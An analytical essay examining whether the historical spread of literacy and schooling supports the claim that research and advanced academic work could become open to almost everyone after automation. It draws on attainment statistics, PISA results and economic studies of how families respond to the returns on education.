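# Does the spread of schooling show that knowledge-intensive work could be open to almost everyone after automation?

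## The argument from schooling and what it has to show

For most of history only a small minority of people went to school or learned to read. In 1820 about one person in ten over 15 could read, according to Our World in Data's *Two centuries ago, only 1 in 10 adults could read*. By 2022, 87% could read and write, or more than five billion people. Over roughly the same period, the share of people with no formal education fell from about 83% to about 14%, according to Voronoi's *The World has Made Substantial Progress in Increasing Basic Levels of Education*.

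Some educators and technologists take this history as a guide to what could happen once machines do most of the work people now do for a living. They expect that, with free time and good teaching, very large numbers of people could take up research, scholarship and other demanding intellectual work.

Knowledge-intensive work, such as law, medicine, engineering or research, rests mainly on long formal training and expert judgement. Advanced academic work is the part of it that adds to a field of knowledge through research or original scholarship. For example, drafting a will is knowledge-intensive work, and discovering where the standard wording of wills came from is also advanced academic work.

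### The argument step by step

Laid out in order, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Two centuries ago few people had any schooling, and many of the educated thought the rest unfit for it.
2. Since then primary schooling has become near-universal in much of the world, meaning that almost everyone in an age group completes it.
3. Most people can therefore reach a level of learning that once belonged to a few.
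4. Automation will free people's time and create enough wealth to support them while they study.
5. It is therefore reasonable to expect that, after automation, advanced academic work will be open to almost everyone.

Sal Khan, founder of the Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons, made nearly all of this argument in a TED talk, *Let's teach for mastery -- not test scores* (2015). He asked his audience to imagine Western Europe 400 years ago, when by his figure about 15% of people could read. A clergyman of the time might have guessed that 20 or 30% could learn to, given a great education system, but the true figure turned out to be close to 100%. Khan then asked what share of people today could master calculus, understand organic chemistry or contribute to cancer research, and suggested that a guess of 20 or 30% would be too low for the same reason.

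Khan argued that schools usually fix the time a class spends on a topic and let the results vary, so a student who understood 75% of one unit moves on to a harder unit that builds on it. The gaps accumulate until the student can't follow the material and decides that he or she has no gift for mathematics. In mastery learning, students stay on a topic until they have learned it, however long that takes. Khan mentioned experiments of this kind in Winnetka, Illinois, about a century earlier, which had good results but needed too much individual attention from teachers to spread. He argued that software removes that obstacle. Automation would also help, though he did not put it this way, because a method that lets slower learners take longer works best for people who have time to spare.

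Khan asked about calculus, organic chemistry and cancer research, but he applied his own estimate of nearly 100% only to calculus and organic chemistry. A few sentences later he was imagining a society in which almost everyone can take part "as an entrepreneur, an artist, as a researcher". Mastery learning is a theory about how students learn things that other people have already worked out, such as calculus, but a researcher has to find something that nobody has worked out yet.

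Khan was bolder in an interview for the podcast Solvable (2019). He guessed that most people would say 1 to 5% of the population could do cancer research or push forward the frontiers of physics, or perhaps 10 to 15% with great schooling, and he suggested that this too was a failure of imagination. He wanted a world in which "the truck driver of today could be the cancer researcher of tomorrow". In his view, free mass public education allowed most people to share in the new jobs of the Industrial Revolution, and societies now need to make a similar bet. Otherwise, he feared, a skilled few would collect the returns from the robots while everyone else lived on a safety net. Khan was urging a policy at least as much as he was making a forecast, and he said only that the truck driver "could" become a researcher.

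The story of the clergyman gives good reason to distrust confident low estimates of other people's abilities, but much less reason to settle on a high one. The fact that people once underestimated how many could learn to read is little evidence of how many can do something far harder.

The clergyman is also invented, and the real opponents of schooling often had other worries. In June 1807 the House of Commons debated a bill by Samuel Whitbread to provide schools for the poor in every parish. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Davies Giddy objected that education would teach the labouring poor "to despise their lot in life", let them read seditious pamphlets and cost the country an enormous sum. Another member, Rose, thought the poor ought to learn to read but had doubts about writing, because men who wrote well left the plough to look for work in a counting house.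 Both men feared what would happen if the schools worked. Wharton came closest to the question of ability when he asked, with some sarcasm, who would examine the pupils to decide which of them were "only fit for the plough".

Supporters of the bill shared many of their opponents' assumptions. Lord Milton said that the country must have a lower order to do its manual labour, and that this order would be better for being well informed. Whitbread promised that with schooling, the ground would be better tilled and masters better served. The House voted by 47 to 13 to send the bill to committee. Automation would remove the grounds for both Giddy's complaint and Whitbread's promise. If machines ploughed the fields, nobody would need to worry about finding ploughmen, and masters would have no use for better-informed ones.

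Other optimists hold parts of the same view without relying on the history of schooling. The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1932), in *In Praise Of Idleness*, argued that modern production could cut the working day to four hours, that education should go further than it usually did, and that everyone with scientific curiosity would then be able to indulge it. He expected only that "at least" 1% of people would probably spend their spare time on pursuits of some public importance. Mortimer Adler, an American philosopher of education, thought that industrial society was making everyone a member of the leisure class. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Education for a Classless Society*, he called the resulting educational problem new and hard to solve. More recently, Every's *After automation* describes learning becoming a lifelong pursuit driven mainly by curiosity.

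Leaders of the AI industry mostly promise teaching. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that children will have virtual tutors in any subject, at whatever pace they need (excerpted in *Sam Altman's The Intelligence Age*, 2024). The investor Marc Andreessen had made a similar prediction a year earlier (Prakash, 2023, *Marc Andreessen predicts that children will have their own A.I.-powered tutors*). Such tutors now exist, but early results are discouraging. *One Click Away* describes a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students with the tutor did no better in mathematics than they would have with Khan Academy practice alone, Barshay (2026) reported in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*. People may also not want to learn hard subjects without an economic reason.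 *Will people be motivated to learn difficult disciplines and skills* puts the chance that even 30% of people would flourish that way at under 10%.

### Three kinds of access

"Open to almost everyone" can mean several things. Suppose a retired bus driver wants to do number theory, the study of whole numbers.

She needs **opportunity**, meaning that others let her take part and she has the equipment to do it. She has a pension and free mornings. She can download lecture notes, ask an AI tutor to explain a proof, and send a paper to a journal that does not require a degree.

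She also needs **capability**, the ability to do the work. In an afternoon she might follow Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number, and after some years she might understand a graduate textbook. Proving something new is harder still, and she may never manage it.

**Demand** means that other people want the work or will pay for it. If she proves a new theorem, another mathematician may build on it and a university may offer her a post. It is also possible that nobody will read it, because an AI system proved a stronger version the week before.

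Schooling figures mostly measure opportunity, and literacy figures mostly measure basic capability. Neither measures whether anyone wanted the work of the newly educated. A society could give a bus driver excellent teaching in mathematics, and she could learn all of it, yet there might still be no use for a theorem she proved. This would hardly matter to someone who only wants to understand number theory, but it would matter a great deal to someone who hopes for an income or for the sense of having contributed something others needed.

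Optimists about people's capability have a better example in physics than in reading. *Math after AI* (Windows on Theory, 2026) points out that general relativity and quantum mechanics took brilliant people centuries to reach, and that universities now routinely teach them to undergraduates. Better abstractions made this possible, and the post predicts that AI will compress its own discoveries so that people can follow them. But physics undergraduates are a small, self-selected group, and they are learning to understand existing theories rather than develop new ones.

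The same essay also discusses demand. Pierre de Fermat, one of the great number theorists, made his living in law, and Charles Darwin lived on his own wealth. States began to pay scientists for pure research only in the seventeenth century, through the royal academies and later the research universities. So research does not have to be a salaried job, and the bus driver could do it unpaid, as Fermat and Darwin did. However, Fermat's contemporaries could not get his results from a machine, whereas people might be able to get such results from one after automation.

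### Partial and full automation

How much demand remains depends on how far automation goes. Under partial automation, machines do some tasks and people are still needed for others. Under full automation, machines do all economically necessary work better or more cheaply than people. The economists Autor and Thompson (2026) describe two similar scenarios in *Beyond Job Displacement*. In one, the kinds of expertise that employers want change quickly, and the main difficulty is moving people from old work to new. In the other, human expertise loses its economic value because machines are more capable and cheaper.

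People often go from talking about automating most work to talking about automating all of it without noticing. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". *Our Servants Will Do That For Us* quotes this definition but takes such systems to mean 100% automation, of meaningful work as well as drudgery, except for a few jobs where a human face is part of the service.

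Khan's 2015 talk describes partial automation. He pictured industrial society as a pyramid, with manual labour at the base, information processing in the middle, and owners, entrepreneurs and creative people at the top. Machines would take over the base and the middle, and education would let almost everyone work at the top. This works only if people are still needed there. By February 2026 Khan was worried about well-paid office work, and told Fortune (2026) that if it shrank by even 10% "it's going to feel like a depression". AI is already solving research problems in mathematics, so full automation would reach the researchers at the top too.

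Even under partial automation, pay is a problem for the argument. The labour economist David Autor (2024) writes in *How AI Could Help Rebuild the Middle Class* that expertise earns a premium in the labour market when it is both necessary and relatively scarce. If nearly everyone became an expert, expertise would no longer be scarce, and there is no reason to think that the high earnings of today's experts would spread along with their skills. Under full automation, human expertise would also stop being necessary. Anyone applying the argument to full automation should therefore drop the promise of well-paid careers and defend only a claim about opportunity and capability.

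### What makes a precedent good

The spread of schooling is a good guide to the future only if three conditions hold.

**The causes that spread schooling must still operate after automation.** There are four main candidates: schooling raised the earnings of people who got it, employers wanted skilled workers, governments had their own reasons to build schools, and families competed for position. Each could weaken or persist after automation for different reasons.

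Economists have two main explanations for why schooling raises earnings. In the human capital account, schooling builds skills and knowledge that make people more productive. In the signalling account, a qualification shows employers abilities, such as persistence, that the schooling did not create. Most graduates probably benefit from both. To the extent that degrees are signals, growth in their number is weak evidence that people have become more capable. Both explanations also depend on employers wanting to hire people.

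That last link is the most exposed to AI. For over a century, new technology raised the demand for educated workers and American schools expanded in response, according to the education news outlet Chalkbeat's summary of work by the Harvard economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz. Chalkbeat warns that AI could reverse this pattern by replacing large numbers of office workers, but adds that nobody knows whether it will. *Rethinking the Race Between Education & Technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, also raises the possibility that automation could be so rapid that even people with advanced education struggle to find work.

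Governments may differ, since a state can want schools for reasons other than skill. One writer, in Times Higher Education's *The history boys and girls*, says that states paid for universal schooling to produce obedient soldiers and workers, and had no intention of admitting working people to intellectual life. This is a polemical account of a complicated history, but if it is even partly right, the politicians who spread schooling had a very different goal from Khan's.

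**The figures must measure the same thing.** Our World in Data's *Literacy rate* counts people who can read and write a simple statement about their everyday life. Someone who can do that may still be unable to follow a newspaper editorial, let alone a research paper. "Higher education" can also mean different things. In *The Promise of Universal Higher Education*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes replied to the economist Fritz Machlup, who doubted that higher education could be universal. Suppes thought that their real disagreement was about the word "higher". He was willing to call secondary education in the United States universal although fewer than 75% of the age group finished high school, and he did not expect Machlup to object. But Machlup defined higher education as "the education of scholars and scientists". Under a looser definition that includes any formal education after high school,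 a country could make higher education nearly universal without producing many more scholars.

Near-universal primary schooling shows that almost everyone can complete primary schooling. It would be direct evidence about research only if some society had already brought almost everyone to the point of doing research, and none has. A defender of the argument can reply that schooling has expanded one level at a time, that each level once seemed to be only for an elite, and that it would be odd for the expansion to stop exactly where it is today. This reply is reasonable, and its strength depends on how high a level the expansion has reached and whether it has slowed.

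## How far schooling has spread, level by level

Primary schooling is near-universal in much of the world, and upper secondary schooling (from about age 15 to 18) is near-universal in a few rich countries. About half of young adults in rich countries have a degree or a similar qualification, and about 1% have a doctorate. The share with degrees has grown more slowly in the past few years than before.

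### The long series

Most of the rise in literacy since 1820 came after 1960. An older edition of the Our World in Data series puts the share of people who could read and write at 12% in 1820, 42% in 1960 and 86% in 2015. *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (UN Statistics Division, 2026) gives 2024 rates of 88% among adults and 93% among people aged 15 to 24.

The early literacy figures are much rougher than the recent ones because nobody was running literacy surveys, so Our World in Data combined several kinds of evidence. For the years before 1800, the historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden estimated how many manuscripts and books western Europe produced per person, then converted this into a literacy rate using book prices and an assumption about how many more books people buy when prices fall. For the nineteenth century, researchers often counted the people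 who could sign their names on marriage documents. Between 1900 and 1950, censuses and official records supplied figures for 26 countries, but some countries counted anyone who could read or write as literate, while others expected people to be able to write a letter. The first global survey, by UNESCO, the UN's education agency, covered the world around 1950. It often gave a range such as 10–20%, and Our World in Data used the midpoint. Even today, many countries simply ask people whether they can read and write.

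The main finding holds despite these weaknesses, because the rise to 88% would be enormous whether the true share in 1820 was 6% or 20%. The weaknesses matter more for what "literate" meant. Some people who signed a marriage document could probably write nothing else, while others could read but had never learned to write. The early standard was therefore often even lower than the modern one.

Average years of schooling have also risen. In 1870, adults aged 25 to 64 had spent an average of about half a year in school, according to estimates by the economists Robert Barro and Jong-Wha Lee, charted by Human Progress. By 2010 the average was 8.56 years, made up of 4.85 years of primary, 3.23 of secondary and 0.48 of tertiary education, which is education after secondary school that leads to a degree or similar qualification. Most of the growth came after 1950. Patrinos (2020), in *The Learning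 Challenge in the 21st Century*, noted that the world average was only about two years in 1950 and had passed seven by 2000.

Barro and Lee also projected averages of 5.03 years of primary, 4.69 of secondary and 0.8 of tertiary education for 2040. Primary schooling would hardly grow, because most people already get it, and about three quarters of the increase would come from secondary school. An average of 0.8 years of tertiary education is equivalent to one adult in five completing a four-year degree and nobody else studying after school. Even with the projected growth, most of the world's adults would therefore not have a university education.

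Estimates of educational attainment for early periods depend heavily on later censuses. Most people finish their education before they are 25, so a woman of 70 who reported in the 1950 census that she had finished primary school had almost certainly done so by about 1900. By grouping the answers by age, researchers can work out how much schooling each generation had, even if no census asked about it when that generation was young. Educated people tend to live longer, so the survivors of a generation usually had more schooling than the generation as a whole, and estimates for the distant past may be somewhat too high.

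### Completing primary and secondary school

Better figures exist for recent decades. The UN's completion rate is the share of young people three to five years past the official age for finishing a level who reached its last grade. The table gives world rates from the UN Statistics Division and the latest figures for sub-Saharan Africa from the division's *Quality education* page.

| Level | World, 2000 | World, 2015 | World, 2024 | Sub-Saharan Africa, latest |
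|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 77% | 84.5% | 88% | 68% |
| Lower secondary | 60% | 73% | 78% | 47% |
| Upper secondary | 37% | 53% | 61% | 28% |

Even these figures are a little uncertain. One of the two UN pages gives 73% for lower secondary completion in 2015, and the other gives 75%.

In sub-Saharan Africa, almost a third of children do not finish primary school, so no level of schooling is near-universal there. Worldwide, two young people in five do not finish upper secondary school. Poverty accounts for much of the gap. Among countries with data, nearly a third have about equal primary completion rates for rich and poor children, but only one does at the upper secondary level.

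The completion rate has risen even though the number of children out of school has grown for seven years in a row, reaching 273 million in 2024. According to the UN, many schools could not cope when poor countries enrolled huge numbers of children around 2000, and large numbers of pupils had to repeat grades. Schools have since adjusted, and repetition in primary schools has fallen by about two thirds on average, so more of the children who start school now finish it. This is progress, but it comes partly from moving pupils through faster, and that part of the gain cannot continue once few pupils repeat a grade.

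Governments do not expect to reach near-universal upper secondary schooling soon. If every country met its own 2030 target, completion would be 94% for primary, 89% for lower secondary and 73% for upper secondary school, according to the World Education Blog's *Benchmarking transforms a global goal into tangible national commitments* (2026). At the current rate, the world would not reach 95% secondary completion until 2105, according to Soroptimist International's *2026 Global Education Monitoring Report* (2026), a summary of UNESCO's latest world report. A straight line through the upper secondary figures since 2015 would reach 95% in the early 2060s, so UNESCO presumably expects growth to slow as countries approach universal completion.

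Secondary schooling has spread much further in rich countries, though it is not universal in all of them. Across the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, 13% of people aged 25 to 34 have no upper secondary qualification, according to the OECD's *To what level have adults studied?*. The share is 41% in Mexico but 1% in Korea, which shows that almost a whole generation can finish secondary school. In India, by contrast, 30% of people aged 25 to 64 had not completed primary school in 2023, according to *Population aged 25 to 64, by highest attained level of education*, a table that Germany's research ministry (BMFTR) compiled from OECD data.

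### Enrolment, graduation and degrees

Statements about how many people "go to university" can be based on different measures. The gross enrolment ratio divides the number of students of any age by the number of people in the five-year age group just past secondary school age. The gross graduation ratio divides the number of people who get a first degree in a year by the number of people at the usual age for getting one. Attainment is the share of an adult age group that holds a qualification.

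Suppose a country has 1,000 people of each age, and 500 people start university each year. Of these, 300 study for five years and graduate, and the other 200 drop out after two years.

- **Enrolment.** At any moment the universities have 300 × 5 + 200 × 2 = 1,900 students. The five-year age group has 5,000 people, so the gross enrolment ratio is 38%.
- **Graduation.** Each year 300 people graduate, out of 1,000 at the usual age. The graduation ratio is 30%.
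- **Attainment.** People now aged 25 to 34 mostly started university more than ten years ago. If only 400 started each year at that time, and the same proportion dropped out, 240 in every 1,000 have a degree. Attainment is 24%.

Half of young people in this country go to university, but three quarters of young adults have no degree. Enrolment can also rise even if no more students graduate. If the 300 students who graduate took seven years instead of five, the universities would have 2,500 students and the enrolment ratio would be 50%.

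The real figures for the world diverge in the same way. The gross enrolment ratio in tertiary education rose from 19% in 2000 to 44% in 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *Dropouts on the rise globally as university participation surges* (2026). The gross graduation ratio rose from 22% in 2013 to 27% in 2024, according to Ethical Marketing News' *Number of students in higher education more than doubled in 20 years*. Among people aged 25 to 34, 23.8% had a tertiary qualification, compared with 15.2% of those aged 45 to 54, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Filipino college graduates on the rise as younger generation outpaces their parents*, which uses UNESCO figures. The graduation figure is somewhat uncertain, because Times Higher Education also reports that graduation is less than half of enrolment, which would put it below 22%.

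Attainment is the best of these measures for judging what almost everyone can do, because it counts people who finished. By that measure, about one young adult in four worldwide has reached the tertiary level. Even tertiary enrolment differs greatly by region, at 80% in Western Europe and Northern America and 9% in sub-Saharan Africa.

In the OECD countries, tertiary attainment among people aged 25 to 34 rose from 27% in 2000 to 48% in 2024, according to the OECD's *Educational attainment at an all time high* (2025). In the European Union, it rose from 27.2% in 2005 to 44.8% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Women lead rise in EU degrees, nearing 2030 target early* (2026). These figures include short vocational courses as well as full degrees. Only 43% of students who start a bachelor's degree complete it on time.

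Few people go on to the highest levels. In the OECD countries, a bachelor's degree is the highest qualification of 29% of women and 22% of men aged 25 to 34, and a master's degree is the highest for 19% and 13%. Only about 1% of either sex have a doctorate, the usual training for research. The average among all adults aged 25 to 64 is also 1%, and Switzerland and Luxembourg, which are among the highest, have 3%. Research training is therefore far from universal anywhere, whereas about 99% of young adults complete secondary school in the country where it has spread furthest.

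### What students and adults can do

Pupils can complete a level of schooling without learning what it is supposed to teach. In 2019 only 58% of the world's pupils had reached a minimum level in reading by the end of primary school, according to the UN Statistics Division. Patrinos, a manager at the World Bank, cited the bank's estimate that more than half of the world's 10-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text. He also cited a UNESCO figure of 260 million children who were in school but could not read.

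The most detailed evidence for older pupils comes from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. In 2025 more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took it. In *International launch of PISA 2025*, OECD Secretary-General Cormann (2026) said that these students, carefully sampled in each country as in an opinion poll, represented about 33 million 15-year-olds in school. The test leaves out those who have already left school, so in countries where many have, the results probably overstate the skills of the whole age group.

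The 2025 round concentrated on science. The OECD sorts the scores into levels, and the average score in its member countries was 482 points. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* describes the levels like this:

- **Below Level 2 (under 410 points): 26% of students.** They may pick out a correct scientific idea in a simple, familiar case, but they cannot reliably use science to explain things or weigh evidence.
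- **Levels 2 to 4 (410 to 632 points): 67%.** At the lower end, students can give a simple explanation of an everyday event and find the evidence in a graph that supports a claim. At the upper end they can spot flaws in an interpretation and justify a simple research design.
- **Levels 5 and 6 (633 points and above): 7%.** Students can work with theories, models and complex data, compare different designs for an investigation and detect faulty conclusions. At Level 6 they can do so in unfamiliar situations.

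The top levels are the closest a school test comes to academic work, and few students reach them. The shares in other subjects are similar, at 8% in mathematics and 6% in reading, according to the news agency Lusa (2026). Even Level 6 is some way short of research. The OECD says it wants each student to become an informed user of science "without necessarily becoming a producer of scientific knowledge".

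The average student scores 151 points below Level 5. Students of about 15 usually gain around 20 points in a year of schooling, so closing that gap would take more than seven years at that pace. The OECD warns against applying the yearly figure mechanically, and nobody knows whether students would keep gaining at the same rate. But the estimate gives a rough idea of how much extra time might be needed under Khan's proposal that slower students should simply take longer.

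PISA also included a new test of computational problem solving, in which students wrote simple programs and built models on a computer. They could use tutorials, examples and feedback during the test, and 26% of students in the OECD reached the top two levels. The share of "top performers" depends a good deal on where the testers draw the line, and the OECD set the levels for this test separately. The difference between 7% and 26% therefore does not show that help during the test raised the top share.

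Meanwhile, the OECD (2026) reported that PISA reading scores fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, or about a year and a half of learning. In 2025, average scores in reading, mathematics and science were all the lowest PISA had recorded, and one student in five was a low performer in all three subjects, up from 16% in 2022. An intake of weaker pupils probably doesn't explain the decline, because between 2022 and 2025 reading scores fell by 20 points among students from advantaged families and by only 4 points among disadvantaged ones.

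The results for adults are not much better. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, last run in 2023, tests people of working age in literacy, numeracy and problem solving. In most OECD countries, adults' literacy and numeracy stagnated or declined between 2012 and 2023 although attainment rose, according to the OECD's *Education at a glance 2025* (2025). Among adults with an upper secondary qualification, 30% scored at or below Level 1 in literacy, meaning they can cope with little more than short, simple texts. Among those with a tertiary qualification, 13% did, according to eolas Magazine's *Education report*. Some of these graduates are immigrants who took the test in a second language. Even so, a degree is a less reliable sign of advanced skills than the attainment figures suggest, and a separate OECD paper (2025) concluded that rising attainment has not always brought stronger skills.

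If countries can produce more graduates without raising average skills, then even if everyone earned a university degree, they would not all have the skills that graduates had when few people had one.

### Is there a ceiling?

Slower growth in tertiary attainment may be a sign that expansion is approaching a limit. From 2000 to 2021 the share of young adults in the OECD with a tertiary qualification grew by about one percentage point a year. Since 2021 it has grown by 0.3 points a year, according to the OECD. Between 2019 and 2024 the share fell by at least two points in Romania, Slovakia, South Africa and Switzerland.

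However, a limit on ability is not the most likely explanation. In Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, the share rose by ten points or more over the same five years. Across the OECD, 55% of young women have a tertiary qualification, compared with 42% of young men. Unless men are much less able to study than women, many more men could get one. The gap by family background is even wider. Among young adults with at least one tertiary-educated parent, 70% have a tertiary qualification, against 26% of those whose parents did not finish upper secondary school. Some of that gap may come from differences in ability or preparation that begin early in life, but money, advice and expectations also differ between these families. The evidence suggests that 48% is well below what people could reach, though it does not show how far below.

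The average ability of students can fall as universities expand, even if nobody becomes less able. People often cite such a fall as evidence of a ceiling, but it is easy to misread. Suppose universities admitted people strictly by their scores on an intelligence test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. If they took the top 10% of the population, their students would average about 126. If they took the top half, the average would be about 112, which is 14 points lower. Real universities select much less strictly, so both averages would be closer to 100.

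The fall in the average is therefore no evidence that today's students learn less than the same people would have learned in the past, and it does not show that the additional students cannot cope with a degree. A fair number of graduates were able to do research when universities took one person in ten, but the fall suggests that the proportion may be smaller when universities take half the population, because most of the added students come from further down the range.

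Ability, as tests measure it, also depends partly on schooling. In a 2018 meta-analysis, the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled the results of many studies to separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of able children to stay in school longer. Some of the studies compared people who went to school before and after a country raised its school-leaving age. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found that extra schooling raised scores on intelligence tests. A ceiling that researchers estimate from today's scores could therefore move if people had more or better education. But the studies mostly covered extra years of ordinary schooling, and an average gain is weak evidence of how many people could reach the far higher level that research requires.

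Optimists mainly reply that people have predicted ceilings on education before and been wrong. This reply is very strong for basic literacy. When UNESCO estimated illiteracy around 1950, it assumed that only 1–2% of people could not learn to read or write because of a disability, and literacy in the most educated countries has come close to that limit. The reply is also strong for secondary school, where Korea has reached 99%. It is weaker but still reasonable for tertiary education, where the share of young adults with a qualification has nearly doubled since 2000 and is still rising fast in several countries.

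The best evidence that far more students could reach the top levels of PISA than the OECD average suggests comes from four prosperous parts of China (Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang), which the OECD treats as one system. Their average science score was 597, which is 115 points above the OECD average, and their scores were less spread out than those of most other high-scoring systems. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the students there reached Level 5 or 6 in science, against 7% in the OECD. Their average mathematics score was 612, close to the point where Level 5 begins, so perhaps half of the students reached the top levels in that subject.

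These are wealthy regions with unusually strong schools, and 15-year-olds who had left school did not take the test. In 11 other systems in the same round of PISA, more than three quarters of students scored below Level 2 in science. The wide range suggests that teaching, family income and student effort account for much of the difference, and that most countries could do far better. But even in the highest-scoring system, most students did not reach the top levels in science, and the test covers material that a good secondary school teaches. Nobody has comparable figures for the ability to do original research, because no country has trained more than a few percent of its people for it. A low share of doctorates is weak evidence that few people could do research, since universities and governments limit the number of funded places.

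## Families and what schooling pays

Schooling costs a family money even where lessons are free, because a child in class is not earning. Economists therefore treat it as an investment people make when they expect to earn more afterwards. If this explains why schooling spread, the spread depended on employers paying educated people more, and automation could end that higher pay.

### When another year pays

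In the standard model, which the economist Gary Becker developed, a student stays in school for another year if the extra earnings it will bring are worth more than the fees plus the wages the student gives up. Those earnings arrive over a whole working life, so the student has to discount them, which means working out what they are worth today. At 5% interest, about 95 now grows to 100 in a year, so a payment of 100 next year is worth about 95 today, and the same payment in 40 years is worth about 14.

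If a year of schooling adds an amount *g* to earnings in each of the next *n* years, and the interest rate is *r*, the value today is:

*g* × [1 − 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)ⁿ] ÷ *r*

At 5% over 40 years, this comes to about 17.16 times *g*.

Suppose a year of schooling costs 20,000 (5,000 in fees and 15,000 in lost wages) and adds 4,000 a year to earnings for 40 years. For someone who would otherwise earn 40,000, that is a 10% gain, the average Patrinos gives for a year of schooling. The gain is worth about 68,600 today, more than three times the cost. If the annual gain fell to 800, it would be worth only about 13,700 today, less than the cost. The break-even gain is about 1,170 a year, so the gain could fall by about 70% before this student had a financial reason to leave.

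The result also depends on how long the gain lasts and on what people without the extra schooling can earn:

| Situation | Cost of the year | Extra earnings | Value today | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20,000 | 4,000 a year for 40 years | 68,600 | Yes |
| Machines take over much of the work of educated people | 20,000 | 800 a year for 40 years | 13,700 | No |
| The gain disappears after five years | 20,000 | 4,000 a year for 5 years | 17,300 | No |
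| A new factory pays school leavers 3,000 a year more | 23,000 | 1,000 a year for 40 years | 17,200 | No |
| Machines do all paid work | 5,000 | Nothing | 0 | No |

At 5% interest, a gain of 4,000 a year has to last about six years to cover the cost of training. A student who expects AI to take over an occupation within five years therefore has a reason not to train for it now, even if it still pays well.

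Under full automation, the extra earnings disappear, but so do the lost wages, because nobody would hire the student. Only the fees are left, and if a government paid those, the student would give up only time and effort. In the model, people would then have no financial reason either to study or to stop, so whether they studied would depend on whether they wanted to.

In the model, a family gains the same whether employers pay for what a student learned or for the certificate. The model also assumes that students know how much they will gain, can afford to wait for it, and care only about money, though none of these is true of everyone.

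### What families do when the return changes

In *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling*, the economist Jensen (2010) tested whether students know what schooling pays. Jensen first surveyed 1,500 households in the Dominican Republic and found that men in their thirties who had finished secondary school earned 41% more than those who had finished only primary school. Interviewers then asked 2,250 boys in the last year of compulsory school what they expected to earn. On average, the boys expected secondary school to add only 9%, and 42% expected it to add nothing. Most said they learned about earnings mainly from people they knew in their community.

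At a randomly chosen half of the 150 schools, the interviewers ended by telling the boys the true averages. A few months later, these boys expected a considerably larger gain than the others. Over the next four years they completed 0.20 more years of school on average, a large effect for a few minutes of conversation. But the share who finished secondary school rose only from 30% to 32%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

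In *Do Labor Market Opportunities Affect Young Women's Work and Family Decisions?*, Jensen (2012) changed the job opportunities themselves in Indian villages. Outsourcing companies, which run call centres and back offices for foreign firms, were paying educated women about twice what other jobs paid people with similar schooling, but few villagers had heard of these jobs. Jensen sent recruiters to 80 randomly chosen villages between about 50 and 150 km from Delhi, and sent none to another 80. The recruiters visited each village three times over three years to explain the jobs, hold practice interviews and help women apply.

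By the end, 81% of girls aged 6 to 17 in the recruiters' villages were in school, against 76% in the other villages. Most of these girls were too young to take one of the jobs, so their parents were responding to what the girls might earn years later. The recruiters helped only women, and boys' enrolment did not change significantly, so something else about the villages is unlikely to have caused the increase.

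Oster and Steinberg (2013), in *Do IT service centers promote school enrollment?*, followed Indian schools over time and found a similar effect without an experiment. When a new call centre or similar office opened, enrolment in nearby primary schools rose by 5%. The increase came from schools that taught in English, the language the jobs required, and extended only a few kilometres from the office. Their survey suggested that people further away had not heard about the jobs. A presentation from IGC (2014), an economics research centre, describes earlier Indian cases with similar results. For example, enrolment rose when new crop varieties raised the returns to schooling in farming during the Green Revolution.

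New jobs can also draw pupils out of school. As Mexico opened up to trade between 1986 and 2000, formal jobs in its export manufacturing industries grew from under 900,000 to over 2.7 million. More than 80% of the workers had not finished high school. Atkin (2012), in *Endogenous Skill Acquisition and Export Manufacturing in Mexico*, compared people from the same area who turned 16 in different years, across 1,808 areas. Those who turned 16 when factories were opening left school earlier than those slightly older or younger. For every 25 new jobs, about one pupil left after grade 9 instead of continuing to grade 12.

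A company might build a factory in a town because many young people there are leaving school and looking for work. Atkin therefore relied on changes in employment at single large firms, which are unlikely to build or close a plant because of how many 16-year-olds leave school in a given year.

The Indian and Mexican results fit the same model, although they look contradictory. The call centres wanted 10 or 12 years of schooling, so they raised the gain from staying in school. The factories hired people with less, so they mainly raised the wages that pupils gave up by staying. Atkin also cites Goldin and Katz's finding that industrialisation slowed the growth of high schools in the early twentieth-century United States. Whether economic growth spreads schooling depends on which workers the new industries need.

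The same thing happened more recently, on a smaller scale, in the United States. Fracking, which releases oil and gas by pumping fluid into rock at high pressure, spread quickly after about 2005 and created many jobs for men without degrees. Cascio and Narayan (2015), in *Who Needs a Fracking Education?*, compared areas with different amounts of oil and gas. In the average area with reserves, fracking had by 2011–15 raised men's expected earnings by about 10% and the share of boys aged 17 and 18 who had dropped out of school by 1.1 percentage points. They found no effect on dropping out among girls, who gained much less from the boom. Earnings rose more for young men than for teenagers, so the boys were probably considering their later prospects as well as the jobs they could get immediately.

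Families clearly respond to pay, but only modestly. Cascio and Narayan estimate that a 10% rise in men's earnings reduced boys' enrolment by about 1.8%, a weaker response than economists had found for the coal boom of the 1970s. Mexico and the fracking areas are also imperfect guides to automation, because pupils there left school for better-paid work, which would not exist under full automation. The comparison would be much closer if AI reduced the pay of educated people and left manual wages high.

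### Schooling without a wage gain

Many children stay in school for reasons other than pay, one of which is that the law requires it. In the Dominican Republic, 80–90% of young people finished primary school, which was compulsory, but only 25–30% finished secondary school, which was optional. The law does not explain the whole difference, since most boys thought that primary school paid well, and teenagers give up more wages than younger children by staying in school. But compulsory schooling can keep pupils in class who would otherwise leave. Jensen cites work by the economist Philip Oreopoulos suggesting that many teenagers in the United States, Canada and Britain drop out earlier than is good for them, perhaps because they give the future too little weight. A government could keep such a law after automation, when schooling no longer raised anyone's pay.

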